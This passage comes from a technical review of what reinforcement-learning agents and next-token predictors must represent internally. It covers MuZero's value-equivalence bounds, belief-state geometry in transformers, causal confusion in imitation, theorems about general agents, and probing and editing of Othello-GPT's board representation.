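where $d_\pi$ weights states by how often the policy visits them. The left side starts from the policy's true values, applies the model's Bellman operator $K$ times and measures how far the numbers move. In a properly equivalent model they would not move at all. Pushing the loss down therefore pushes down a ceiling on the error.

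The proof goes from samples to averages to planning:

1. The average of a squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error, so the loss on individual games limits the model's errors in expected reward and expected value.
2. The value term for the present state limits how far the learned values are from $v_\pi$.
3. The value term for step $K$ and the reward terms limit how far the model's $K$-step predictions are from the environment's. The triangle inequality combines this with the error in the learned values.

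The second step carries over to the bound only if the largest value error in any state is at most some constant $g$ times the typical error in visited states. This condition can fail, because a network can be accurate in the states the policy usually visits and badly wrong in others.

The bound is also loose. With MuZero's Atari settings ($\gamma=0.997$, $K=5$, $n=10$) and the most favourable possible $g$, $C$ is about 4,800. When rewards or transitions are random, the loss cannot reach zero even for a perfect model, so the bound stays above zero too. The result explains why MuZero's training pushes the model towards proper equivalence, but it does not show that any trained MuZero is close to it.

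A more important limitation for planning is that the bound covers only one policy, while guaranteeing an optimal policy requires covering all deterministic ones. A search considers moves that the current policy would rarely make, and the bound gives no guarantee for those moves. Grimm and colleagues tried to cover more policies by storing past versions of MuZero's policy and adding a loss for their value functions. Over 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, this produced a small but significant improvement in the median score.

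Voelcker and colleagues found another problem with stochastic models. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A perfect stochastic model and the environment each draw one of these values independently. The draws differ half the time, so the average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an average squared error of 25, so the loss favours models with too little randomness. With targets like MuZero's, the learned values can also be wrong even when the model is perfect, because training pulls together the values of different states that could have followed the same state.

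They fix this by drawing several samples from the model, subtracting an estimate of the unwanted variance, and training the values separately with an ordinary method. This clearly improved the MuZero-style version in simulated humanoid control. They also prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can be value equivalent for one step even in a random environment, which helps explain why MuZero's original design worked so well. In the example above, such a model needs only an internal state worth 5, even if the game has no such position.

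This freedom can conflict with the consistency losses that made EfficientZero work. In a random environment, a deterministic model that minimises a squared consistency loss predicts the average encoding of the possible next observations. The value of that average equals the average of the values only if value is a linear function of the encoding, up to a constant. Otherwise the consistency and value losses have different minima, and training on both is a compromise between predicting encodings and predicting value.

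## What next-token prediction requires a model to track, compared with value prediction

MuZero's loss lets its model discard any fact that does not affect rewards, values or policies. A network trained on next-token prediction can instead discard any fact that does not help it predict tokens. Discarding a fact that does help makes its predictions less accurate, even if the fact only becomes relevant a hundred tokens later.

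The next-token loss covers every position in the sequence. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a network that predicts these exactly after every possible history also gives exact probabilities for all longer continuations. If a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them) produces the data, such a network contains enough information to recover the automaton. If the process is random and the tokens reveal its state only gradually, exact prediction requires a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given the tokens so far.

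### How an ideal observer updates a belief

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain this with a tiny process called Zero-One-Random. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats, so a sample might read 011010011. It is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves among hidden states and emits a token with each move. Its three states are $S_0$ (about to emit the fixed 0), $S_1$ (about to emit the fixed 1) and $S_R$ (about to emit the random bit). The observer knows these rules but starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle and sees only the tokens.

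Write the belief as a row of probabilities $\eta$. Let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The rule moves each state's probability along the transitions that could have produced the token, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

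The observer starts with probabilities $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$ for $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$. If the first token is 1, the 1/3 at $S_0$ is eliminated, because $S_0$ never emits a 1. $S_1$ always emits a 1, so its 1/3 moves to $S_R$. $S_R$ emits a 1 half the time, so half of its 1/3, or 1/6, moves to $S_0$. Rescaling gives $(1/3,0,2/3)$. If the next token is 0, the 1/3 at $S_0$ moves to $S_1$, half of the 2/3 at $S_R$ moves to $S_0$, and rescaling gives $(1/2,1/2,0)$.

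| Tokens seen | Belief over $S_0,S_1,S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the next two are 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before any token and after 10, the observer gives the next token even odds, but the two beliefs lead to different predictions one step later. If a 0 comes after 10, the process must be in $S_1$ and the following token must be 1, but if the first token is a 0, the chance of a 1 after it is only 2/3. A network that merged the two beliefs because they agree about the next token would give the wrong odds for the token after that. The last row is a more extreme case, since an observer who knows exactly where the process is in its cycle gives the same odds for the next token as one who knows nothing about its position.

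Tracking the Zero-One-Random process is harder than running it, because the process has three hidden states, but an observer can hold seven different beliefs about the current state on the way to certainty. For some other small processes, the number of possible beliefs is infinite.

A recurrent network carries a summary forward and cannot look back at earlier tokens. For its next-token predictions to be the best possible, that summary must provably contain all the information the past gives about the future. A transformer can look back and could in principle recompute the belief state at every position, so Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that the claim extends to transformers. An accurate predictor has to distinguish histories that lead to different futures, but it can ignore hidden facts that never affect a token. It does not have to represent the "true" hidden states, because infinitely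 many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences.

### Belief states in trained transformers

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from known hidden Markov models. They calculated the correct belief about the hidden state for every input, then used linear regression to predict it from the network's activations. Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and each token gives partial evidence about the state. The correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The regression recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream.

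Three results suggest that the fractal isn't just an artifact of fitting a linear regression to 64 numbers, which might seem able to produce almost any shape. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers kept the same fractal but assigned its points to the wrong inputs, the regression put everything at the centre of the triangle.

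In Mess3, beliefs and next-token probabilities have much the same geometry, so a network that computed only next-token probabilities could produce a similar picture. The second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It separates beliefs from next-token probabilities because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the transformer's representations of each pair of beliefs. These distances followed the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) much more closely than the distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2=0.31$).

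For RRXOR, the regression succeeded only on the joined activations of all layers. This fits the theory, because the last layer has to deliver only the next-token probabilities, and by then the network can have dropped distinctions that don't affect them. A network may therefore track the state even if a probe of one layer doesn't find it.

These experiments show that belief states can be read from a network's activations. They did not test whether editing those beliefs changes the predictions. The processes were also small, with at most five hidden states and three tokens. In a board game or ordinary text, a full belief state would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it. The experiments found that beliefs were represented linearly, but accurate prediction doesn't require this, since someone has since built by hand a transformer that solves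 RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs.

Later work goes some way towards explaining how a transformer computes a belief. The update rule works through the tokens one at a time, while attention processes them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in a Mess3 transformer approximates

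$$\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big(\pi T^{|z_s}T^{\,d-s}-\pi\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any evidence, $T^{|z_s}$ updates it on token $z_s$ alone, and $T^{d-s}$ lets that evidence fade over the steps since. Each token adds a correction that doesn't depend on the other tokens. The result is also a fractal, but it differs from the correct belief geometry, and the feed-forward network after attention reshapes it to match. The theory predicted the attention weights and the directions of the corrections in advance, which is stronger support than a good regression fit.

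Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, used processes that no finite classical model can track, but that can be described compactly with the mathematics of quantum theory and its generalisations. Transformers and recurrent networks found these compact descriptions, with largely the same geometry in both. This suggests that the networks learn an efficient summary of what the past implies about the future, which may not correspond to any list of ordinary hidden states.

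*Transformers learn factored representations*, by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), studies compression. The researchers ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. A joint belief over all the combinations would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained transformer used about 11, even when it had room for the joint version. The researchers then randomised some tokens, which makes the five beliefs depend on each other, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still fell to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded only later. In these processes each separate belief corresponds one-to-one with a next-token distribution, so the experiment is about how networks organise their predictions and adds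 nothing to the RRXOR evidence about the more distant future. It does show that a network has not always reached the best solution under the loss when training stops.

### The same corridor under two objectives

A small example shows how the two objectives differ. A corridor has two squares, A and B, followed by a goal. At each step the player moves left or right, and moving left from A leaves the player at A. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and the discount factor is 0.9. A lamp alternates between red and green, starting from a random colour. A log lists the lamp's colours and the player's actions in order, such as "red, right, green, right".

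The first lamp colour in each log is chosen at random from two equally likely colours, and each later one is determined by the colour before it. A token predictor that tracks the lamp can predict the later colours with no loss, while one that ignores it can do no better than even odds, which adds one bit of loss for each of those tokens (0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used earlier). The lamp has no effect on the game, but its colours count towards the loss as much as any other token.

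A value model can omit the lamp without losing accuracy only if the policies under consideration ignore the lamp too. If the player always moves right, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.9 under either colour, and the reward and policy targets do not depend on the colour either. But if the player moves right on green and left on red, B has a different value under each colour, and a model without a lamp cannot give both. When the lamp is green at B, the player enters the goal, so the position is worth 1. When it is red, the player steps back to A as the lamp turns green, returns to B as it turns red, and repeats this forever, so the position is worth 0.

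The proof by Grimm and colleagues about irrelevant features assumes this condition. MuZero can satisfy it on its own because it computes its policies from its internal state. If that state contains no information about the lamp, the policies cannot depend on the lamp. But nothing in the loss requires MuZero to discard information about the lamp. The lamp's colour is in the input, and the screen-reconstruction experiments with EfficientZero showed that the representation function can retain much more than its targets require.

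Value prediction can also require information that token prediction does not. Suppose the goal sometimes holds a prize worth another 1, and a sign at the entrance shows whether it is there. The player sees the sign and goes right either way, and the log records neither the sign nor the prize. A value model has to retain what the sign showed, since B is worth 2 with the prize and 1 without it. If both cases are equally common, a model without this information does best to predict 1.5 and has a squared error of 0.25 every time. A token predictor without it is no less accurate, because no token depends on the prize.

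So neither objective is simply more demanding than the other. In *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a representation which predicts rewards and the next observation can also predict its own next state, and that any representation which predicts rewards and its own next state is sufficient for the optimal values. The reverse implications can fail. This does not make token prediction the more demanding objective, because their observation-predicting class must also predict rewards, which a token predictor can't learn to do from a log that omits the prize. Their proof also assumes that the representation updates step by step from its previous state, which they note is not true of transformers. They list MuZero as predicting optimal values and rewards without having to predict its own next state, and leave its class as "unknown". EfficientZero,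 which has a consistency loss, belongs to the self-predicting class.

Neither objective trains a model to predict the results of actions missing from its data. Suppose all the games come from a player who never moves left. The token predictor learns to give "left" almost no probability, and its loss never depends on what it would predict after that word. MuZero's training applies the dynamics function only to actions that the player took, so no training target constrains its output for "left". Both networks can still make predictions about moving left, but these depend on how they generalise from other moves. MuZero normally generates its own games, so it can correct some of these errors, while a network trained on a fixed log cannot. If MuZero's model wrongly predicts a large reward to the left, the search will favour that move, MuZero will play it, and the next round of training will correct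 the prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that moving left is bad, the search will avoid the move and the error can last.

### Actions as evidence and actions as hypotheses

In the corridor with the sign, the player walked right whether or not there was a prize. If the player instead walks right only when the sign announces a prize, the word "right" in the log becomes evidence of a prize, and a good token predictor will use it. But someone who cannot see the sign learns nothing about the prize by considering whether to walk right. Training on logs teaches a model how likely a prize is when the player has walked right, but planning requires an estimate of how likely a prize is if one chooses to walk right without seeing the sign.

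*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the problem using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. The model then acts in the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, adds that choice to the sequence and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2.

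Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. A model that takes the action as evidence updates by

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(o\mid a,\theta)\times P(a\mid\theta)\times P(\theta).$$

An action that someone sets from outside, without knowing $\theta$, is an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. Such a choice carries no information about $\theta$, so the middle factor drops out:

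$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(o\mid a,\theta)\times P(\theta).$$

The observation that follows still counts as evidence.

Their second example is a row of five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The recorded expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating the expert picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pick as the expert's, the pick raises its probability that machine 3 is best from 0.2 to 0.6, and the loss lowers it only to 0.33, which is still higher than before it played. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the pick itself changes nothing and the loss lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.08. In three simulated runs of twenty rounds, the model settled on the wrong machine twice when it treated its picks as the expert's, and found the best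 machine every time when it treated them as interventions.

A language model can mistake its own guesses for evidence because the tokens it generates enter the context in the same form as everyone else's. If it guesses a restaurant's menu, it may then treat the guess as if it came from someone who had read the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the context already reveals the hidden fact, and none when the person being imitated knew nothing that is missing from the model's context. Chess transcripts are close to the second case, because the earlier moves determine the position for anyone who reads them. A new move therefore reveals nothing hidden about the board, though it may be evidence of how strong the player is.

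The proposed remedy is to let the model act and have an expert show what the right action would have been at that point. A fixed collection of recordings cannot provide these corrections, because it contains no expert responses to the model's own mistakes. Learning to intervene correctly from recordings alone was still an open problem when the paper was written.

MuZero avoids only part of this problem. Its dynamics function takes a candidate action as input, as a model of interventions should, and its current internal state draws on all the observations MuZero received before choosing its first action. But later actions in the training data depended on observations that the unrolled model does not receive. This leads the model to overvalue the "open, take" sequence in the earlier box example.

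### What competence at many goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what a system must contain, given what it can do, however it was trained. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, where every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state and receives a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between several such sequences, and $n$ is called its depth.

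Suppose that on every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.3 and goals of depth 101, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ gives the probability to within about 0.07. Even with $\delta=0.5$, the error is at most 0.09. But for a rare transition with probability 0.001, the bound at that depth is more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may contain no information about it.

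The proof recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. To estimate how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, one gives the agent a goal of trying the action many times and reaching $s'$ on either at most $k$ of the tries or more than $k$. The agent's first move commits it to one of these options. A competent agent chooses the likelier one, so as $k$ increases, it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" near the expected number of successes. If it switches at around $k = 30$ for 100 tries, the transition probability is about 0.3.

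In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) shows that simpler bets are enough. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching $s'$ on one try. The agent bets either on reaching $s'$ on the next try or on missing it several times in a row. If an optimal agent prefers the bet on three misses to the bet on one hit, then $p<(1-p)^3$. If it prefers the bet on one hit to the bet on four misses, then $p>(1-p)^4$. These two choices alone place $p$ between about 0.28 and 0.32.

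The theorem is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because the proof relies on goals that are bets on transition frequencies. An agent that always bets well on how often an action succeeds has, almost by assumption, information about that frequency. Richens and colleagues correctly point out that the proof needs competence on only a small set of simple goals, but these goals are unusual, and an agent could be very useful without being good at them.

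Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta<1/2$, and to agents that do not see the full state. Oddly, the second extension holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the assumption of near-optimality guarantees that the agent bets correctly on them. After its first move, the agent can act at random and need not notice when it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed counted as well as eventual success.

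*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) handles hidden states more naturally by defining the bets in terms of future observations. Suppose an outcome has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both. However it bets, its success rate is on average 44% below the best possible, so an agent with low average loss must distinguish the two histories. This argument parallels the one for belief states, but applies to agents that make decisions. It has the same limit, since no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

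Nayebi's version for fully visible environments also requires good performance only on average over the diagnostic goals, rather than on every goal as in the original. This is more realistic, and an experiment by Richens and colleagues had already suggested that it might be enough. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely on some goals, so the original theorem provided no useful guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

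Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. They also note that their main theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. For example, an enormous table of correct responses to every goal would satisfy the theorem without any planning.

A language model that follows instructions roughly fits the form the theorem requires, with the instruction as the goal. If the model reliably succeeds at long sequences of goals in some environment, the theorem implies that its policy encodes that environment's transitions. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular language model meets this condition, and in which environments, since low next-token loss does not establish it.

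### What a single task leaves open

MuZero learns each game for one reward, so the theorem does not apply to it. An optimal policy for one reward still carries information about the environment, because it would not be optimal in most other environments. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, a 2026 paper, calculates this information as $n\log m$ bits for $n$ states and $m$ actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, as in the Richens experiment, this is about 46 bits, while a full table of transition probabilities has 1,900 free parameters.

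Action values, which give the expected return from taking a particular action first, are more informative than the policy. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies when action values determine the transitions. In the corridor, if the player takes the best actions afterwards, moving right from A is worth 0.9 and moving left from A or B is worth 0.81. An observer who knows the reward and the value of each square can infer that moving left leads to A, because 0.81 is 0.9 times the value of A. One reward is enough here because A, B and the goal all differ in value. It isn't enough to identify the lamp's color, because A is worth the same whether the lamp is red or green. The same problem arises in mazes where several squares are equally far from the exit. The calculation also needs a correct value for moving left, which a player who never moves left has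 no data to learn.

Letcher and colleagues prove that one reward function is enough to recover the transitions of a deterministic, finite environment, unless it happens to give two states the same value. If transitions are random, their general guarantee needs at least as many goals as states, because a single value cannot distinguish a gamble from a certain outcome with the same average. They also developed a method that fits a transition model to an agent's action values, policy and known rewards. Fewer goals were enough when they tested it in three versions of a four-room grid world. Recovery was almost perfect with 1 goal in the deterministic version, 4 in the version with wind and 20 in the version with random teleporting.

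They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to target positions, using only four goals, and extracted its model. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the original agent trained only on positions. To reach a position, the agent needed accurate values for states that differed in speed, and these values were enough to reconstruct how the arm's speed changes.

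## Reading and editing the board state inside sequence models trained on games

Theorems about good predictors and capable agents establish what a network must represent if it performs well enough, but researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out what it does represent. This is easiest when they know the true state exactly, as they do in board games, where a short program can compute the position after any list of moves.

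Most of this work uses Othello, a two-player game on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Players take turns placing a disc of their own colour on an empty square. The new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move passes. Suppose black starts with D4 and E5 and white with D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. The transcript after black's move is the single token "C5", with no mention of the disc that changed colour.

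### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues called their small Othello transformer Othello-GPT. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The network starts with random weights and never receives a board, the rules, or information about which squares are adjacent. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 140,000 championship games from two online archives and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

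They then gave each network unfinished games from outside its training set and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. The gap between the two trained networks may be due as much to the amount of data as to the style of play, since the championship set has less than 1% as many games.

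The 0.01% figure covers only the network's most probable move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. This total grows over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. If the network sampled moves from its predictions, it would break the rules much more often than 0.01% of the time.

Memorised transcripts can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million synthetic games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on test games. Some of the same boards may have appeared in training, since different move orders can lead to the same position. The test doesn't show whether the network had learned the board or a large stock of local patterns.

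### Probing for the board

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square at each layer to classify the square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others had a hidden layer, which let them compute nonlinear functions of the activations. As a control, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights. The table gives the error rate at the best layer for each case.

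| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes were only slightly more accurate on trained networks than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a form that was nonlinear "in an essential way".

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the nonlinear probes may have computed the board rather than read it from the activations. The control is some evidence against this, because an untrained network's activations also carry information about the moves, and the nonlinear probes could not compute an accurate board from them. However, random weights may present the moves in a form that is harder to use. Editing the activations provides better evidence.

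### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probes read, Li and colleagues changed one square in the network's activations and checked its next predictions:

1. They run the network on an unfinished game and read the board $B$ with the probes.
2. They choose one square and a new colour for it, which defines a target board $B'$.
3. At a chosen layer, they adjust the activations $x$ at the latest move until the probes read $B'$. The probes' weights stay fixed, and each adjustment is a step of gradient descent on the activations, $x'\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\partial\mathcal{L}(p(x),B')/\partial x$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probes' output $p(x)$ is from the target and $\alpha$ is the step size.
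4. They let the next layer run and repeat the edit there, and so on up to the last layer.
5. They compare the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on $B'$.

The fourth step is needed because the layers share the residual stream. In one example, an edit at the fifth layer changed a disc's colour, but the next layer changed it back. The new colour persisted after further edits.

In the opening above, suppose the edit turns D5 back to white after black has played C5. White's legal moves would then be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. A network that used the edited board should give its five highest probabilities to these squares, and C6, which was legal before the edit, should no longer be among the top five.

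For each edited board with $N$ legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's top $N$ moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. On 1,000 positions from legal play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they did not edit the activations. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so any incorrect list has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the list was entirely correct in at least 94% of cases.

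They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. With the edit, the network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without it. This is the more impressive result, because no transcript in the training data leads to such a board, yet the network still predicted the moves the rules would allow on it.

The edits are good evidence that the network uses its board representation to choose moves. They don't establish that the representation is coherent over all positions, because each edit changes one square after one game. Cao and colleagues cite work in which an Othello network trained on championship games treated the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it. A network can therefore pass the probing tests and still fail a test of consistency.

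Li and colleagues also used their edits to find which squares matter for a given prediction. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the examples they show, the synthetic network's prediction depends almost entirely on the discs that make the move legal, while the championship network's prediction also depends on many other squares. This fits the training data, because random play requires only the rules, but predicting an expert's move requires some sense of which moves are good.

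### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained with black and white labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same synthetic network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was 90.9% accurate after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh. With black and white labels, its accuracy never rose above 75%.

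A little algebra explains the difference. For a given disc, let $r=1$ if it belongs to the player about to move and $r=-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p=1$ if black is about to move and $p=-1$ if white is. The disc is black exactly when $rp=1$. Suppose the network stores $r$ and $p$ as two separate directions in its activations. A linear probe for "black" needs numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that $ar+bp+c$ is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Adding the inequalities for the two black cases, $(r,p)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, gives $2c>0$, while adding those for the two white cases, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, gives $2c<0$. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can identify the color by multiplying $r$ by $p$.

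The relative labels also suit the task better. The rules are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on where the mover's and the opponent's discs are, whatever their colours. A network that stores "mine" and "yours" can therefore use one set of rules for every move. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so follow one player's moves.

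Nanda and colleagues also simplified editing. They added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer, instead of running gradient descent. Changing a disc's owner this way led to 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the older method's 0.12. Erasing a disc led to 0.02, versus 0.11 with the older method. Without any edit, the error count was about 2.7 in both tests.

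Probing results therefore depend on the labels the researcher picks. A low score may mean that the network lacks the information or stores it in other terms. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and add that whether a code is linear or nonlinear depends partly on how one describes the quantity being stored. A neuron that stored the square of the distance between two objects would be a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

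If OthelloGPT held a second copy of the board in another form, an edit to one copy might leave the other intact. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for a second copy in the activations after the sixth layer. They removed the directions that their linear probes used, then trained new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from random guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a nonlinear one.

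The probes in these studies treat "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" as unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses probes built to exploit the distinction between squares and colours. The network's representation of the board may therefore be more orderly than a list of 64 separate facts.

### How much of the score comes from the moves alone

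A high score is less impressive if simple facts about the input already give most of the answer. In Othello, a program that records who placed each disc but ignores every change of colour will get many squares right. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a classifier given only who placed each disc and how long ago. It was 80% accurate at labelling squares black, white or empty, and 64% accurate on occupied squares alone.

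Garg calls this accuracy the floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe accuracy}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes colour changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% against a floor of 81%, covering 92% of the distance from the floor to perfect accuracy. This is hard to explain unless the network computes which discs change colour.

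Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white was 89% accurate, which covered only 45% of the distance from the floor to perfect accuracy. This understates what such a probe can do, because Garg used fewer training positions than Li and colleagues. Their probe had a 1.7% error rate and would cover about 91% of the distance, measured against the same floor. Garg also notes that the floor would be higher if the simple classifier could estimate colour changes with a rough rule, which would lower all the scores.

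### Where in the network the board matters

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a range of smaller Othello networks, down to a single layer with one attention head. Even the smallest predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from it, about as accurately as from the first layer of the larger networks.

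However, editing the one-layer network's board had little effect on its predictions, so researchers can read this state but the network doesn't appear to use it. This is partly expected, because only the final readout comes after the layer that the probe reads, which leaves little computation for turning a board into a list of legal moves. Edits worked about as well in a network with four layers and one attention head as in the eight-layer network.

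Hazineh and colleagues edited the eight-layer network one layer at a time. Edits to the middle layers changed the predictions, but edits to the last two layers had no effect, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there. Apparently, the network has already used the board state by then. This result also eases a worry about the original experiment, which repeated its edits up to the final layer and so might have written the answer directly into the output. If it had, edits to the last layers alone should have worked.

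The single-layer edits were also less effective late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may then rely on surface statistics, since few continuations are left. Nanda and colleagues found related evidence by checking at which layer the board and the legal moves first become correct. From about move 30 onwards, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. The pattern held even when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

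The network still uses its board state late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited every layer in positions after move 30, it averaged 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. A rougher method may also be good enough at that stage, because most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be playable. Nanda and colleagues propose that the network has several ways to find a legal move, and that using the board state is one of them.

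### Many local rules

A game of Othello lasts up to 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, which run one after another. It therefore can't compute the board as a person would, by replaying the game and changing the discs' colours after each move.

Attention can identify empty squares in one step, since a square is empty if nobody has played there. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% after it. They also found that the network represents changes to the board, using linear directions that encode which discs the latest move captured. Subtracting the direction for one captured disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board without that capture.

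Working out who owns each disc is harder. Some researchers think the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually but not always right. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron that earlier work found in the second layer. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is reasonable because a move at A4 often captures the discs next to it. It is wrong when the opponent has no disc at the far end to complete the capture, and other parts of the network then have to correct the error.

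The objection is that a network built from such rules has no model of Othello, only a large set of shortcuts that happen to produce the right board. Judging this objection requires knowing how many neurons follow such rules and what the rules are about. Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it captured. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation. These neurons respond to interpretable conditions, such as a diagonal pattern that makes a particular square playable.

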